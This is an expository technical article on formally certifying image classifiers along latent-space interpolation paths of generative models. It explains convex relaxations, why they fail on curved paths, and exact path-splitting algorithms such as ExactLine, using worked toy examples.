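# Certifying image classifiers along latent-space interpolation paths of generative models

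## What does it mean to certify a classifier along a latent-space path?

Neural network verification studies how to prove statements about a trained network's outputs, whereas testing only tries the network on examples. Most of this work on image classifiers concerns pixel changes too small to notice, but certification along a latent-space path concerns visible changes. A generative model, a network that produces images, turns one picture into another through a continuous series of pictures. The task is to prove that a classifier answers as required on every picture in the series, or on at least a stated share of them. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) first demonstrated such proofs, on photographs of faces, with the verifier ApproxLine. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presented ApproxLine's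 successor, GenProve.

### A head that turns

The standard example starts with a photograph of a face looking to one side and its mirror image, which looks the other way. An encoder, a network that compresses images, maps each picture to a latent vector. In the 2020 experiments, this was a list of 32 or 64 numbers, compared with 12,288 for a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. The generator, or decoder, rebuilds an approximate image from a latent vector. The space of all such vectors is the latent space. Given a vector halfway between the two encodings, a good generator produces one face at an intermediate angle, rather than two half-transparent faces on top of each other. Moving the vector from one encoding to the other turns the head.

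Two kinds of generative model supply such paths. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder learns to map each image to a small cloud of latent vectors, while the generator learns to rebuild the image from any vector in that cloud. A penalty during training keeps the clouds close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, which leaves fewer gaps between them. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator turns random latent vectors into images while a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish those images from real photographs. A plain GAN has no encoder, so finding a path between two given photographs requires adding one. Mirman and colleagues tried VAEs and an autoencoder they adapted from a GAN.

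The classifier was an attribute detector for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "bald" and "young". None of these labels describes head pose, so all 40 outputs should stay the same as the head turns. A change in any of them is an error in the detector or the generator.

### One number in place of infinitely many images

Let x₀ be the photograph, x₁ its mirror image, and z₀ and z₁ the latent vectors that the encoder assigns to them. The latent path is the straight segment between these vectors:

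z(α) = z₀ + α(z₁ − z₀), with α from 0 to 1.

The image path is the set of images G(z(α)), where G is the generator. It is usually curved in pixel space because G is nonlinear. It begins at G(z₀), the generator's reconstruction of the photograph, which differs somewhat from the photograph.

The classifier f takes an image and returns a list of scores. Since its input has the same size as the generator's output, the two can be joined into one deeper network, the composed network f∘G, which maps a latent vector to scores. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes this step as absorbing the generator into the classifier. The formula for z(α) can be added as a first layer, which gives a function of one variable, h(α) = f(G(z(α))). Certifying the classifier on the infinitely many images along the path then means proving a property of h for every α between 0 and 1.

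A toy case with two pixels shows both what this gains and why the problem is still not trivial. Let the latent vector be a single number z, and let G(z) = (max(0, z), max(0, −z)). The path from z₀ = −1 to z₁ = 1 begins at the image (0, 1), where only the second pixel is bright. It then darkens to (0, 0) and ends at (1, 0), so in the plane of the two pixels it has a right-angled corner. Let the detector report an attribute whenever x₁ + x₂ − 0.25 is positive, where x₁ and x₂ now stand for the two pixel values. Along the path this score is

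h(α) = |2α − 1| − 0.25,

which is 0.75 at both ends and falls to zero or below for α from 0.375 to 0.625. The detector gives the right answer on both end images and the wrong one on a quarter of the path. A plain cross-fade between the end images would not have revealed the fault, because on every cross-faded image the two pixels sum to 1 and the score stays at 0.75.

The field's standard benchmarks already include composed networks of this type. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe one benchmark that joins a generator of sheared handwritten digits to a digit classifier, and another that joins a GAN's generator to its discriminator. Both compose the networks in the same way, but their inputs are small regions of latent space instead of lines.

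### Properties of the whole path and of a share of it

A specification is a set of inputs X together with the set of outputs Y permitted on them. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write the general problem of verifying a network f as x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y. A specification covers far less than full correctness. As Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks*, nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and anyone who could would probably not need a neural network. It is much easier to specify that the classifier's answer must not change when the image is altered in a particular way.

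For a latent path, the deterministic property is

for all α in [0, 1]: f(G(z(α))) ∈ Y.

If the classifier must choose class t, Y contains the score lists in which t has the highest score. If it must detect attribute i, Y contains the score lists in which score i is positive. A proof of this property is a deterministic certificate.

The toy detector fails the deterministic property, and a bare "no" hides the fact that it is right on three quarters of the path. The probabilistic property captures this:

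Pr[f(G(z(α))) ∈ Y] ∈ [l, u], with α uniform on [0, 1].

A probabilistic certificate is a proof, with specific numbers for l and u, that the probability lies between these bounds. In an example from Mirman and colleagues, l = 0.95 and u = 1, so the detector finds the attribute on at least 95% of the interpolated points. The probability refers only to the choice of α, and the bounds themselves are certain.

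Equal steps of α are equal steps in latent space but need not be equal steps in the angle of the head, so "95% of the path" does not mean 95% of the turn. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) defines a similar share as a ratio of volumes, which requires an input set of non-zero volume. A line in a 64-dimensional space has zero volume, but measuring the share over α avoids this problem because the interval of α has length 1. A share of 1 is still very slightly weaker than the deterministic property, since an isolated failing point has no length and does not reduce the share.

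An exact analysis can sometimes find where along the path the answer changes, as well as giving a verdict or a percentage. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, do this for a related kind of path that needs no generator because it runs through the space in which a vision-language model compares images with text. In their example, a picture of gyoza becomes steadily more triangular on a scale from 0 to 1. The certified answer is "gyoza" up to 0.77 and "samosa" beyond.

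### Soundness, completeness and statistical confidence

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it certifies every true property. *FAME* (2026) describes soundness as the absence of false positives and completeness as the absence of false negatives.

The simplest unsound method is to check a few points and certify the whole path if they all pass. In the toy case, the score is positive at α = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so this method would certify a property that fails on a quarter of the path.

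Interval arithmetic fails in the opposite way. This method replaces each number in the network with a lower and an upper bound and carries the bounds from layer to layer. Suppose the property to prove is that the two pixels of the toy image never sum to more than 1.5, which is true because their sum never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic starts from z between −1 and 1, finds that each pixel lies between 0 and 1, and concludes that the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, so the verifier must return "unknown". *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) explains the usual remedy, which is to split the input set and bound each part separately. Here one split at z = 0 is enough, because one pixel is exactly 0 on either side and the sum is therefore at most 1.

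Soundness and completeness also apply to bounds on the share of the path that is classified correctly. Suppose a verifier proves that the toy detector is right for α below 0.3 and above 0.7, proves that it is wrong between 0.4 and 0.6, and cannot settle the rest. The bounds are then l = 0.6 and u = 0.8, which are sound because the true share of 0.75 lies between them. The verifier is incomplete because it cannot prove the true claim that the detector is right on at least 70% of the path. Bounds of 0.8 and 0.9 would be unsound because they exclude the true share. Bounds of 0 and 1 are always sound but uninformative, so the width u − l matters as much as soundness. Mirman and colleagues recorded bounds of 0 and 1 whenever a method ran out of time or memory.

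A statistical guarantee is weaker because it comes from random samples and can be wrong, with at most a stated probability. The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, a range for an unknown proportion computed from the number of successes in a sample. If someone draws twenty random values of α in the toy case, there is a probability of about 0.3% that all twenty land where the detector is right. The 95% interval then runs from about 0.83 to 1 and misses the true value of 0.75. The method allows for a small proportion of such draws. When Mirman and colleagues compared their verifier with sampling, they set the confidence for sampling at 99.99%, while the verifier's own bounds always hold. Boetius and colleagues call sampling-based methods "probably sound" and prefer bounds that hold with certainty for high-risk applications.

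Even when an algorithm is sound and complete, the software that implements it may not be. In the regular track of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for 8 of 13 tools. The counts ranged from one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, to 955 for Agate, an early prototype. They include both false verdicts and violations reported without a valid counterexample. Some errors may be missing from the counts, because the correct answer to most tasks is unknown and a false certificate is discovered only if another tool produces a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses that gap with 26 networks containing 206 deliberately planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find.

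A complete verifier can decide every case given enough time, but in practice time is limited. On 60,000 robustness tasks for six networks, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 undecided after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of the tasks for one network. Rounding also complicates verification. Many verification algorithms treat a network as a function on real numbers, while computers run it with finite precision. Ladner and colleagues note that the status of a case very close to a decision boundary can depend on the details of the arithmetic.

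### Attribute consistency and whom to trust

For attribute detectors, Mirman and colleagues condense the probabilistic property into one quantity, the attribute consistency of a path:

Cᵢ(z₀, z₁) = Pr[sign fᵢ(G(z(α))) = t], with t = sign fᵢ(G(z₀)) and α uniform on [0, 1].

Here fᵢ is the detector's score for attribute i, and t is its prediction at the start of the path. In the toy case the consistency is 0.75.

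The calculation is always the same, but its interpretation depends on which network one has reason to trust. If the generator can be trusted to show one person turning their head, low consistency is evidence of a fault in the classifier. If the classifier can be trusted, low consistency is evidence of a fault in the generator, which may have drawn a face that loses its hair halfway through the turn. If there is no reason to trust either, the calculation still measures whether they agree, and a drop in consistency proves that something is wrong but not which network is at fault.

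Consistency measures stability rather than correctness, because t is the detector's own output at the start of the path. A detector that outputs "no" for every image has a consistency of 1 on every path, and so does one that is wrong at the start of every path and stays wrong. To measure correctness, one can replace t with the true label of the photograph, as Mirman and colleagues did when they tested the effect of adding a moustache.

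### The usual alternative: small changes to every pixel

Most certificates for image classifiers use a different input set, the norm ball. Liu and colleagues write it as {x : ‖x − x₀‖ₚ ≤ ε}, all images within distance ε of an image x₀. Under the common ℓ∞ norm, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel value. The permitted changes are small, with ε between 1/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range (about 3% at most) in the 60,000 tasks just mentioned.

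A turning head does not fit into such a set. Where dark hair moves in front of a bright wall, a pixel can change by more than half the brightness range. A ball wide enough to allow this would let every pixel change that much independently, so it would also contain random static and other people's faces. No classifier could or should assign one label to all of these images. The same difficulty arises with age, hair colour and moustaches, which Mirman and colleagues list in the 2021 paper among the changes that generative models learn.

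Rotations and shifts of an image have simple formulas, and some verifiers handle them directly. Yuan, Wang and Su observe in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* that most certification research covers only pixel changes, blurring and a few geometric operations of this kind. Changes in weather or facial features have no such formula. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives the example of a street sign under varying amounts of snow, and proposes defining the set of snowy images through the latent space of a generator that has learned them from data.

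Criticism of the small-change rule is older than these methods. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) found no concrete security scenario that required the rule, though the paper also credited its precision with making follow-up research easy. The norm ball has the advantage of covering every direction of change at once, in all 12,288 dimensions of a small colour image. A latent path covers one direction, over a much greater distance, so a certificate for the turning head gives no protection against slight noise on one of its frames. The ball is also convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, while the image path is curved and therefore not convex. Many verifiers that scale to large networks depend on convex sets.

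## Why do convex approximations of the path fail?

Verifiers that scale to large networks usually process a set of inputs at once. They begin with a simple shape that contains every input in the specification. For each layer, they compute another shape large enough to contain everything the layer can produce from the previous one. If the last shape lies inside the set of permitted outputs, the property holds. Most verifiers use convex shapes, which take little memory to store and little computation to transform. When the path of images is curved, convexity alone can prevent the verifier from proving a true property.

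The networks considered here alternate between affine and ReLU layers. An affine layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, so it maps convex sets to convex sets. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer replaces every negative value with zero, y = max(0, x), which can put a corner in a straight line. Suppose the input x of one ReLU neuron lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0, the neuron copies its input, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. Most verifiers handle both cases exactly. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable. Its graph has a kink at x = 0, so no convex set can match it exactly.

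### Three ways to follow a moving dot

A generator with two pixels is enough to compare the usual methods:

G(α) = (ReLU(1 − 2α), ReLU(2α − 1)), with α from 0 to 1.

This example reverses the two-pixel path of the earlier toy case, going from (1, 0) through (0, 0) to (0, 1). A dot fades out in one pixel and then appears in the other. The property to prove is that the image never shows two dots at once, or min(x₁, x₂) < 0.25. This holds by a margin of 0.25 because one pixel is always exactly 0. Both ReLUs receive values between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. To isolate the effect of the shapes, we assume that the verifier can always find the largest value of min(x₁, x₂) in its set.

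Interval arithmetic keeps only a box, so it loses precision even at the affine layer. It treats 1 − 2α and 2α − 1 as unrelated numbers between −1 and 1, although one is always the negative of the other. The ReLU then turns each range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)], which gives the full unit square. The square includes the corner (1, 1), which has two bright dots and a minimum of 1, so the proof fails.

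A zonotope preserves the link between the two numbers. It writes each neuron as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. With α = 0.5 + 0.5ε₁, the inputs of the two ReLUs are −ε₁ and ε₁, and affine layers cause no loss at all. At an unstable ReLU, the usual zonotope method encloses the kinked graph between two parallel lines:

y = ωx + μ/2 + (μ/2)ε, where ω = u/(u − l), μ = −lu/(u − l) and ε is a new noise symbol.

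Here ω and μ are both 0.5, so the pixels become

x₁ = 0.25 − 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ and x₂ = 0.25 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.25ε₃.

The zonotope loses precision at the ReLUs because the new symbols ε₂ and ε₃ vary independently. Setting ε₁ = 0 and ε₂ = ε₃ = 1 gives the image (0.5, 0.5), whose minimum is 0.5. The zonotope even contains images with negative brightness.

Linear-bound verifiers, such as DeepPoly and CROWN, store one line below and one line above each neuron's output. For an unstable ReLU the upper line is y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the graph. The lower line is either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, whichever encloses the smaller area. The verifier then substitutes these inequalities backwards through the network until they depend only on its input. For the moving dot the result is

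0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 − α and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ α.

The upper bounds 1 − α and α equal the pixel values of a plain cross-fade between the end images. At α = 0.5 they allow (0.5, 0.5), so the smaller of the two pixel values can still be as high as 0.5.

The more elaborate shapes do help on ordinary convex input sets. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) applies all three to a small ReLU network to prove that one output stays above the other when each of the two inputs may change by up to 0.3. Boxes cannot prove this because they give overlapping ranges for the two outputs. Zonotopes prove a difference of at least 0.11, and linear bounds prove a difference of at least 0.2. For the moving dot, the same improvements reduce the worst value from 1 to 0.5, which is still twice the limit.

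### The double exposure

The image (0.5, 0.5) appears in every case because a convex set that contains both end images also contains their pixel-wise average. For the dot, the average shows two dots at half brightness. For a turning head, it shows a face looking left overlaid on a face looking right, an image that a good generator never produces on the path. Mirman and colleagues explain that convex methods work poorly on latent paths because the verifier has to prove the property for this averaged image too.

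No convex shape that contains the dot's path can exclude the average, (0.5, 0.5). The smallest such shape, the path's convex hull, is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), and the average lies on its long edge. Every convex set that contains the path also contains this triangle, so none of them can prove the property.

Some verifiers never write down a set of images. They collect inequalities for every layer of the composed network, including inequalities that tie the pixels to α, and solve them all together at the end. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that this does not help as long as each inequality concerns a single layer. Split a network into a first part f₁ and a second part f₂, and let X be a convex input set with flat sides, such as a latent segment. The best lower bound that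 such a verifier can give on the output is at most

min f₂(conv(f₁(X))),

where conv denotes the convex hull. With the generator as f₁ and the classifier as f₂, this is the classifier's lowest score on the hull of the image path, double exposures included. The result holds even if the verifier relaxes all neurons of a layer jointly and as tightly as possible.

This argument shows that the proof must cover the averaged image, but the classifier may still give the right answer there. A glasses detector, for example, might respond correctly to a double exposure of someone wearing glasses. If the images that satisfy the property form a convex region, the hull lies inside that region whenever the path does, so a verifier that uses the hull can prove the property whenever it holds. This is true of any property that puts a single limit on a weighted sum of pixels, such as the earlier requirement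 that the two pixels sum to at most 1.5. But the images with min(x₁, x₂) < 0.25 form an L-shaped region, and the hull cuts across its inner corner, taking in images outside the region. Deep classifiers can have far more irregular regions, so having to cover averaged images is a serious obstacle in practice. In the digit experiments of Mirman and colleagues, two zonotope methods proved nothing.

### Cutting the path into pieces

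The argument also assumes that one convex set covers the whole path. Splitting the dot's path at α = 0.5 is enough for even interval arithmetic to succeed, as one split was in the earlier toy case. On each half, one pixel is exactly 0, so the minimum is 0 on both boxes. The verifier still uses convex sets, but neither of them contains both end images.

The cut can miss the corner and the proof can still work. If the cut is at some c below 0.5, the second piece still contains the end of the first dot, with brightness up to 1 − 2c. The box proof works as long as this brightness is less than 0.25, so c must be above 0.375 and, by symmetry, below 0.625. The convex hull of each piece is tighter than its box, so using it widens the range to between 1/3 and 2/3.

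Cutting the path into more parts does not always help. Two equal parts were enough for the proof, but with three, the middle part runs from α = 1/3 to α = 2/3 and contains the corner. Each pixel reaches 1/3 in that part, so the box contains (1/3, 1/3) and the proof fails. Five equal parts work because both pixels stay at or below 0.2 in the shorter middle part. In this example, success depends on the location of the cuts as well as their number.

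Mao and colleagues show that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation gives the exact range of the output if the input set is cut into pieces that each remain convex after every layer. If a piece becomes non-convex at some layer, exact bounds are no longer guaranteed. For a path, it is enough to cut wherever a ReLU switches between outputting zero and copying its input, because each piece then stays straight throughout the network. Boxes need more cuts, because the box around a straight diagonal piece also contains points that are not on the piece.

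The number of pieces a proof requires also depends on the relaxation. Mao and colleagues compared the worst-case number of pieces when a verifier splits at unstable neurons until its bounds are certain to be exact. The tightest layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more pieces than a method that relaxes each neuron separately, and in one constructed example it needs exponentially fewer than DeepPoly. However, it takes much more computation per piece. The number of pieces can grow much faster for regions with several latent dimensions than for a latent path, which can be cut along only one direction.

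### The convex relaxation barrier

A different difficulty has a confusingly similar name. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, studied small pixel changes, for which the input set is already convex. The loss they measured comes from relaxing each ReLU separately. The tightest convex set around the graph of one unstable ReLU is a triangle, given by

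y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

Salman and colleagues showed that a large family of verifiers, including many that seemed unrelated, can do no better than a linear program that uses this triangle at every unstable neuron. They solved that program in experiments that took more than 22 years of processor time. One of their digit classifiers had been hardened against attacks that change each pixel by up to 0.1. An exact solver with a one-hour limit bounded its error rate under such attacks between 16.25% and 34.37%, but the best relaxation in the family could guarantee only that the rate was at most 61.59%. The gap was much smaller for a network trained to make the relaxation tight, which had a true error rate of 14.45% and a guaranteed upper bound of 17.24%.

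This loss appears on its own when a network computes the maximum of two numbers as max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If both inputs range over [0, 1], the input set is a convex square and the true maximum is 1. The triangle relaxation allows ReLU(x₁ − x₂) to be as large as 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 0.5, which gives an output bound of 1.5. Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues avoid this in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* by considering the neuron together with the separate inputs that feed it. Their relaxation adds the inequality ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂, which reduces the bound to exactly 1. In general, the relaxation may need exponentially many inequalities per neuron, but an algorithm can find a violated one in linear time and add inequalities only as needed.

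The relaxation of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues does not improve the bound for the moving dot. Each ReLU in that generator has α as its only input, so the relaxation reduces to the triangle. The triangles already give the exact convex hull of the image path, so the whole gap between the true value of 0 and the bound of 0.5 comes from the shape of the path.

Mao and colleagues connect the two difficulties by showing that non-convex sets also arise inside ordinary classifiers, even when the input set is convex. In one of their examples, the first layers map a square to a triangle with two arms that extend along the axes to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1| from its two inputs, u₁ and u₂. The lowest output is 1, but the convex hull also contains (1, 1), the midpoint between the ends of the arms, where the output would be 0. Relaxing several layers jointly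 does not solve the problem in general. For any fixed fraction of the layers less than the whole, there is a network on which the error in the bound is arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues call this a "universal convex barrier". A relaxation that spans the entire network does give exact bounds, but Tjandraatmadja and colleagues point out that computing it is no easier than the original verification problem.

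Functions of one variable are not inherently hard for convex relaxations. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that every continuous piecewise-linear function of one variable can be computed by some ReLU network that a multi-neuron relaxation analyses exactly. The score along a latent path is such a function whenever the generator and classifier are piecewise-linear. In the dot example, min(x₁, x₂) is 0 for every α, so replacing the original network with one that always outputs 0 would make the proof immediate. Finding such a replacement for a given generator and classifier is harder. Mao and colleagues prove that an equivalent network with exact bounds always exists, but their construction uses the exact output range, which the verifier is trying to find.

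### PROVEN and the trivial lower bound

One might hope that a convex method could at least prove the property for part of the path. Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, offer a way to turn linear bounds into probabilities. Let g(x) be the classifier's margin, the score of the correct class minus that of a competitor, and let gᴸ(x) be a linear function that never exceeds g(x) on the input set. Whenever gᴸ is positive, g is positive too, so for a random input X

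Pr[g(X) > 0] ≥ γ_L, where γ_L = Pr[gᴸ(X) > 0].

The right-hand side is much easier to calculate because gᴸ is linear. Weng and colleagues designed the method for random pixel noise. By accepting a failure probability of 0.01%, they could certify noise levels up to 78.9% higher than those certified by a worst-case analysis on small networks, and up to 32.8% higher on large ones.

Mirman and colleagues expect PROVEN to return only γ_L = 0 on latent paths. They reason that the double exposures prevent a convex relaxation from proving a meaningful bound, so the linear function gᴸ never rises above 0. The probability that gᴸ is positive is then 0, which makes the certificate uninformative. Their experiments did not include PROVEN, so they did not test this prediction.

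The prediction needs a stronger assumption than the averaged-image argument provides. A failed proof for the whole path means that gᴸ is zero or negative somewhere, whereas γ_L = 0 requires this almost everywhere. The moving dot shows the difference. Its margin is

g = 0.25 − min(x₁, x₂) = 0.25 − x₁ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

which equals 0.25 on the whole path. Fast-Lin, one of the verifiers on which PROVEN can build, uses a lower line with the same slope as the upper one. This gives gᴸ = −0.25 for every α, and γ_L is 0 as predicted. CROWN can use the lower line ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≥ 0 instead, which gives gᴸ = α − 0.75. That is positive for α above 0.75, so PROVEN would certify a quarter of the path, although the true share is 100%. In deep networks the errors of many layers accumulate, which makes a bound of 0 plausible but not inevitable. Cutting the dot's path at α = 0.5 makes every ReLU stable on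 each half. The linear bound then equals the true margin of 0.25, and PROVEN would certify the whole path.

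## Can a path be followed exactly through a neural network?

Cutting the dot's path at α = 0.5 made every ReLU stable and every bound exact. Nobody can spot the right cuts by eye in a large network, but they are simple to calculate if the generator and the classifier are both piecewise-linear, meaning affine on each of finitely many input regions. Networks of affine and ReLU layers have this property. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) presented ExactLine, an algorithm that finds all the cuts. Mirman and colleagues later built ApproxLine on the same idea.

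### Cutting where a neuron switches

ExactLine keeps a list of points along the path. Each entry holds a value of α and the activations that the network has produced there so far. The activations between neighbouring points lie on a straight segment, so a short list describes infinitely many inputs. The list starts with only the two ends of the path, α = 0 and α = 1.

An affine layer maps a segment to a segment, so the algorithm only has to apply the layer to the points on the list. A ReLU layer bends a segment wherever a coordinate changes sign. Suppose that a coordinate has the value a at one end of the segment and b at the other, with opposite signs. At a fraction t of the way along, its value is a + t(b − a), which is zero at

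t = a/(a − b).

The algorithm calculates this fraction for every coordinate that changes sign, sorts the fractions and adds a point to the list at each one. It then applies the ReLU to all the points and moves on to the next layer.

Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate this with a small network that takes a person's age and income and returns a loan-approval score and a premium. The path runs from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 a year to a 30-year-old earning $50,000. Just before the ReLU layer, the score rises from −1 to 2 and the premium falls from 4 to −2. The formula gives cuts at 1/3 and 2/3 of the way, at ages of about 23.3 and 26.7. The ReLU sets the score to zero before the first cut and the premium to zero after the second.

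In the moving-dot generator, the two inputs to the ReLU layer go from (1, −1) to (−1, 1). Both change sign at t = 1/2, so ExactLine adds one point to the list, at α = 0.5. The ReLU in the margin takes x₁ − x₂ as input, which is 1, 0 and −1 at the three points. This input does not change sign inside either piece, so checking the margin at these points is enough to prove that two dots never appear at once.

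A neuron that responds to the total brightness, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), does bend the path again. Its input is 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 at the three points, so it changes sign halfway along each piece, at α = 0.25 and α = 0.75. Two pieces become four:

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image (x₁, x₂) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |
| Input of the neuron | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
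| Output of the neuron | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The neuron is active only for α below 0.25 and above 0.75, which together make up exactly half of the path. The cut at α = 0.5 has no effect on this neuron because its output is zero on both sides. Sotoudeh and Thakur note that deleting such superfluous points always leads to the same shortest list. In real networks there is usually nothing to delete, because a layer has so many neurons that a cut almost always bends the path for at least one of them.

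### Why the result is exact

The proof shows, layer by layer, that the true activations are an affine function of α on every piece and that the list holds their true values at the ends of the piece. This holds at the start because z(α) is affine in α. It remains true after an affine layer because an affine function of an affine function is affine.

Before a ReLU layer, each coordinate is affine on a given piece, so it changes sign there at most once. Cutting the piece at these sign changes leaves pieces inside which no coordinate changes sign. The ReLU then copies some coordinates and sets the others to zero along the whole of each piece. This is multiplication by a fixed diagonal matrix of ones and zeros, which is affine, so the claim holds after the ReLU too. A piece may shrink to a single point, for example when every neuron in a layer outputs zero, but it keeps its range of α.

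A finite number of checks now settles the deterministic property. The score lists in which class t has the highest score form a convex set, so if both ends of an output segment lie in that set, the whole segment does too. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021), a paper on the successor to ExactLine, states the rule for any permitted set that is a polytope, a bounded convex shape with flat sides. If one end of a segment lies outside the permitted set, its α identifies an actual image on the path that violates the property. The method is therefore sound and complete in exact arithmetic.

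The four evenly spaced checks of the first toy detector missed its fault because none fell at α = 0.5, where its score bends. ExactLine would have put a point there and found a score of −0.25.

### Max pooling

Many image classifiers also contain max-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values with the largest of them. The output is affine as long as the same entry stays the largest, so ExactLine cuts the segment whenever another entry takes the lead. If entry m leads and goes from Qₘ to Rₘ along the segment, entry i catches up with it at

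t = (Qᵢ − Qₘ)/((Rₘ − Qₘ) − (Rᵢ − Qᵢ)).

The algorithm calculates this fraction for every other entry, cuts at the smallest fraction ahead of its current position, and repeats with the entry that becomes the largest there. For example, a window's three values might change from (3, 2, 0) to (0, 2, 3). The second entry overtakes the first at t = 1/3, and the third overtakes the second at t = 2/3. The first and third entries are equal at t = 1/2, but this needs no cut because the second is larger than both.

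A pooling window with s entries adds at most about s cuts and takes on the order of s² steps. If a ReLU follows the pooling layer, the algorithm can ignore changes in which entry is largest while the largest value is negative, because the ReLU sets that value to zero. For other piecewise-linear layers, the algorithm only needs to cut the segment where it crosses the boundary between two affine regions.

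### What "polynomial for fixed depth" means

A ReLU layer with N neurons can cut a segment into at most N + 1 pieces. The next layer can do the same to each piece, so L layers can produce up to (N + 1)^L pieces. For a fixed L, this grows like N^L.

Yuan and colleagues apply this bound to a classifier with L layers of width N that receives its images from a generator. They assume that the generator has about as many layers as the classifier, because larger images require more layers in both. The composed network then has about 2L layers, so the complexity is O(N^(2L)), or O((N²)^L). For a complete verifier that works on a whole region, they quote O((2^N)^L), because each of the N neurons in a layer can be on or off, which makes 2^N combinations per layer. The bound for a line is smaller because a line has only one dimension, and a neuron that switches cuts it at a single point.

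With N = 100 and L = 5, the bound is about 10^150 for a region and 10^20 for a segment, which is still too many pieces to compute. "Polynomial for fixed depth" describes only how the bound grows with width. If all layers become twice as wide, the bound for a segment rises by a factor of 1,024, while the bound for a region is squared. If the classifier and the generator each gain one layer, the bound for a segment rises by a factor of 10,000. The number of pieces may therefore still grow exponentially with depth.

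Some networks do show this growth. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) describes one with a single input between 0 and 1 and four ReLU neurons in each layer. The first layer produces a zigzag that twice climbs from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Each of its four slopes covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the second layer repeats the full zigzag on every slope, making 16 pieces. Ten such layers have only 40 neurons but produce more than a million pieces.

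Networks like this need carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) added slight random noise to the weights of a similar sawtooth network, which destroyed most of the pieces. They also proved that in networks with random initial weights, the average number of pieces along a line is proportional to the number of neurons. A typical neuron's input does not swing back and forth very often along the line, so each neuron adds only a few cuts.

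The theorem does not show how training changes the number of pieces, so Hanin and Rolnick counted them in small, fully connected digit classifiers during training. Along lines from the origin through training images, the count stayed close to the number of neurons. Counts were also far below the worst case in the larger convolutional networks that Sotoudeh and Thakur tested. In three classifiers for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, lines from a black image to a test image had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that their tool took 20.8 seconds for 100 lines through the smallest of these networks and 615.5 seconds, or about 6 seconds per line, for 100 lines through the largest.

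Much larger classifiers still required a lot of time and memory in 2019. Following one line through a network for ImageNet, a benchmark of large photographs, took over an hour, mainly because of the max-pooling layers. The activations at thousands of points could fill hundreds of gigabytes, so the program had to process the line in sections.

### Why generators bend the path more

All of these counts come from classifiers whose inputs follow straight lines in pixel space. A latent path first passes through a generator, which probably adds more pieces. Each straight piece of an image path is a cross-fade between the two images at its ends, so a generator that produced only a few long pieces would show different images visibly overlaid. To turn a head convincingly, it must produce many short cross-fades between nearly identical images. Even a single dot that moves along a row of 64 pixels,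 fading from each pixel directly into the next, traces a path of 63 pieces.

A good classifier, by contrast, should keep giving the same answer while the head turns, so its output need not bend, although its hidden neurons may still switch on and off. Mirman and colleagues call the number of pieces a generator produces its "generative resolution" and expect better generators to produce more. The classifier then has to process each piece and may split it further. ApproxLine limits the number of pieces by merging some into boxes, so its analysis is no longer exact.

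### Aircraft, attributions and adversarial examples

Sotoudeh and Thakur did not use generators, but their three applications show what an exact analysis can reveal about a line that samples miss.

The first concerned ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise pilots how to avoid collisions with other aircraft. The networks have five possible outputs: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. Sotoudeh and Thakur varied the distance of an approaching aircraft in a head-on encounter. Between distances where the advice was "weak left", ExactLine found a stretch of "strong left" that did not appear in a plot made from samples. They also combined many lines into a grid and found an area behind the aircraft where an intruder on the left could cause a weak left turn, towards the intruder.

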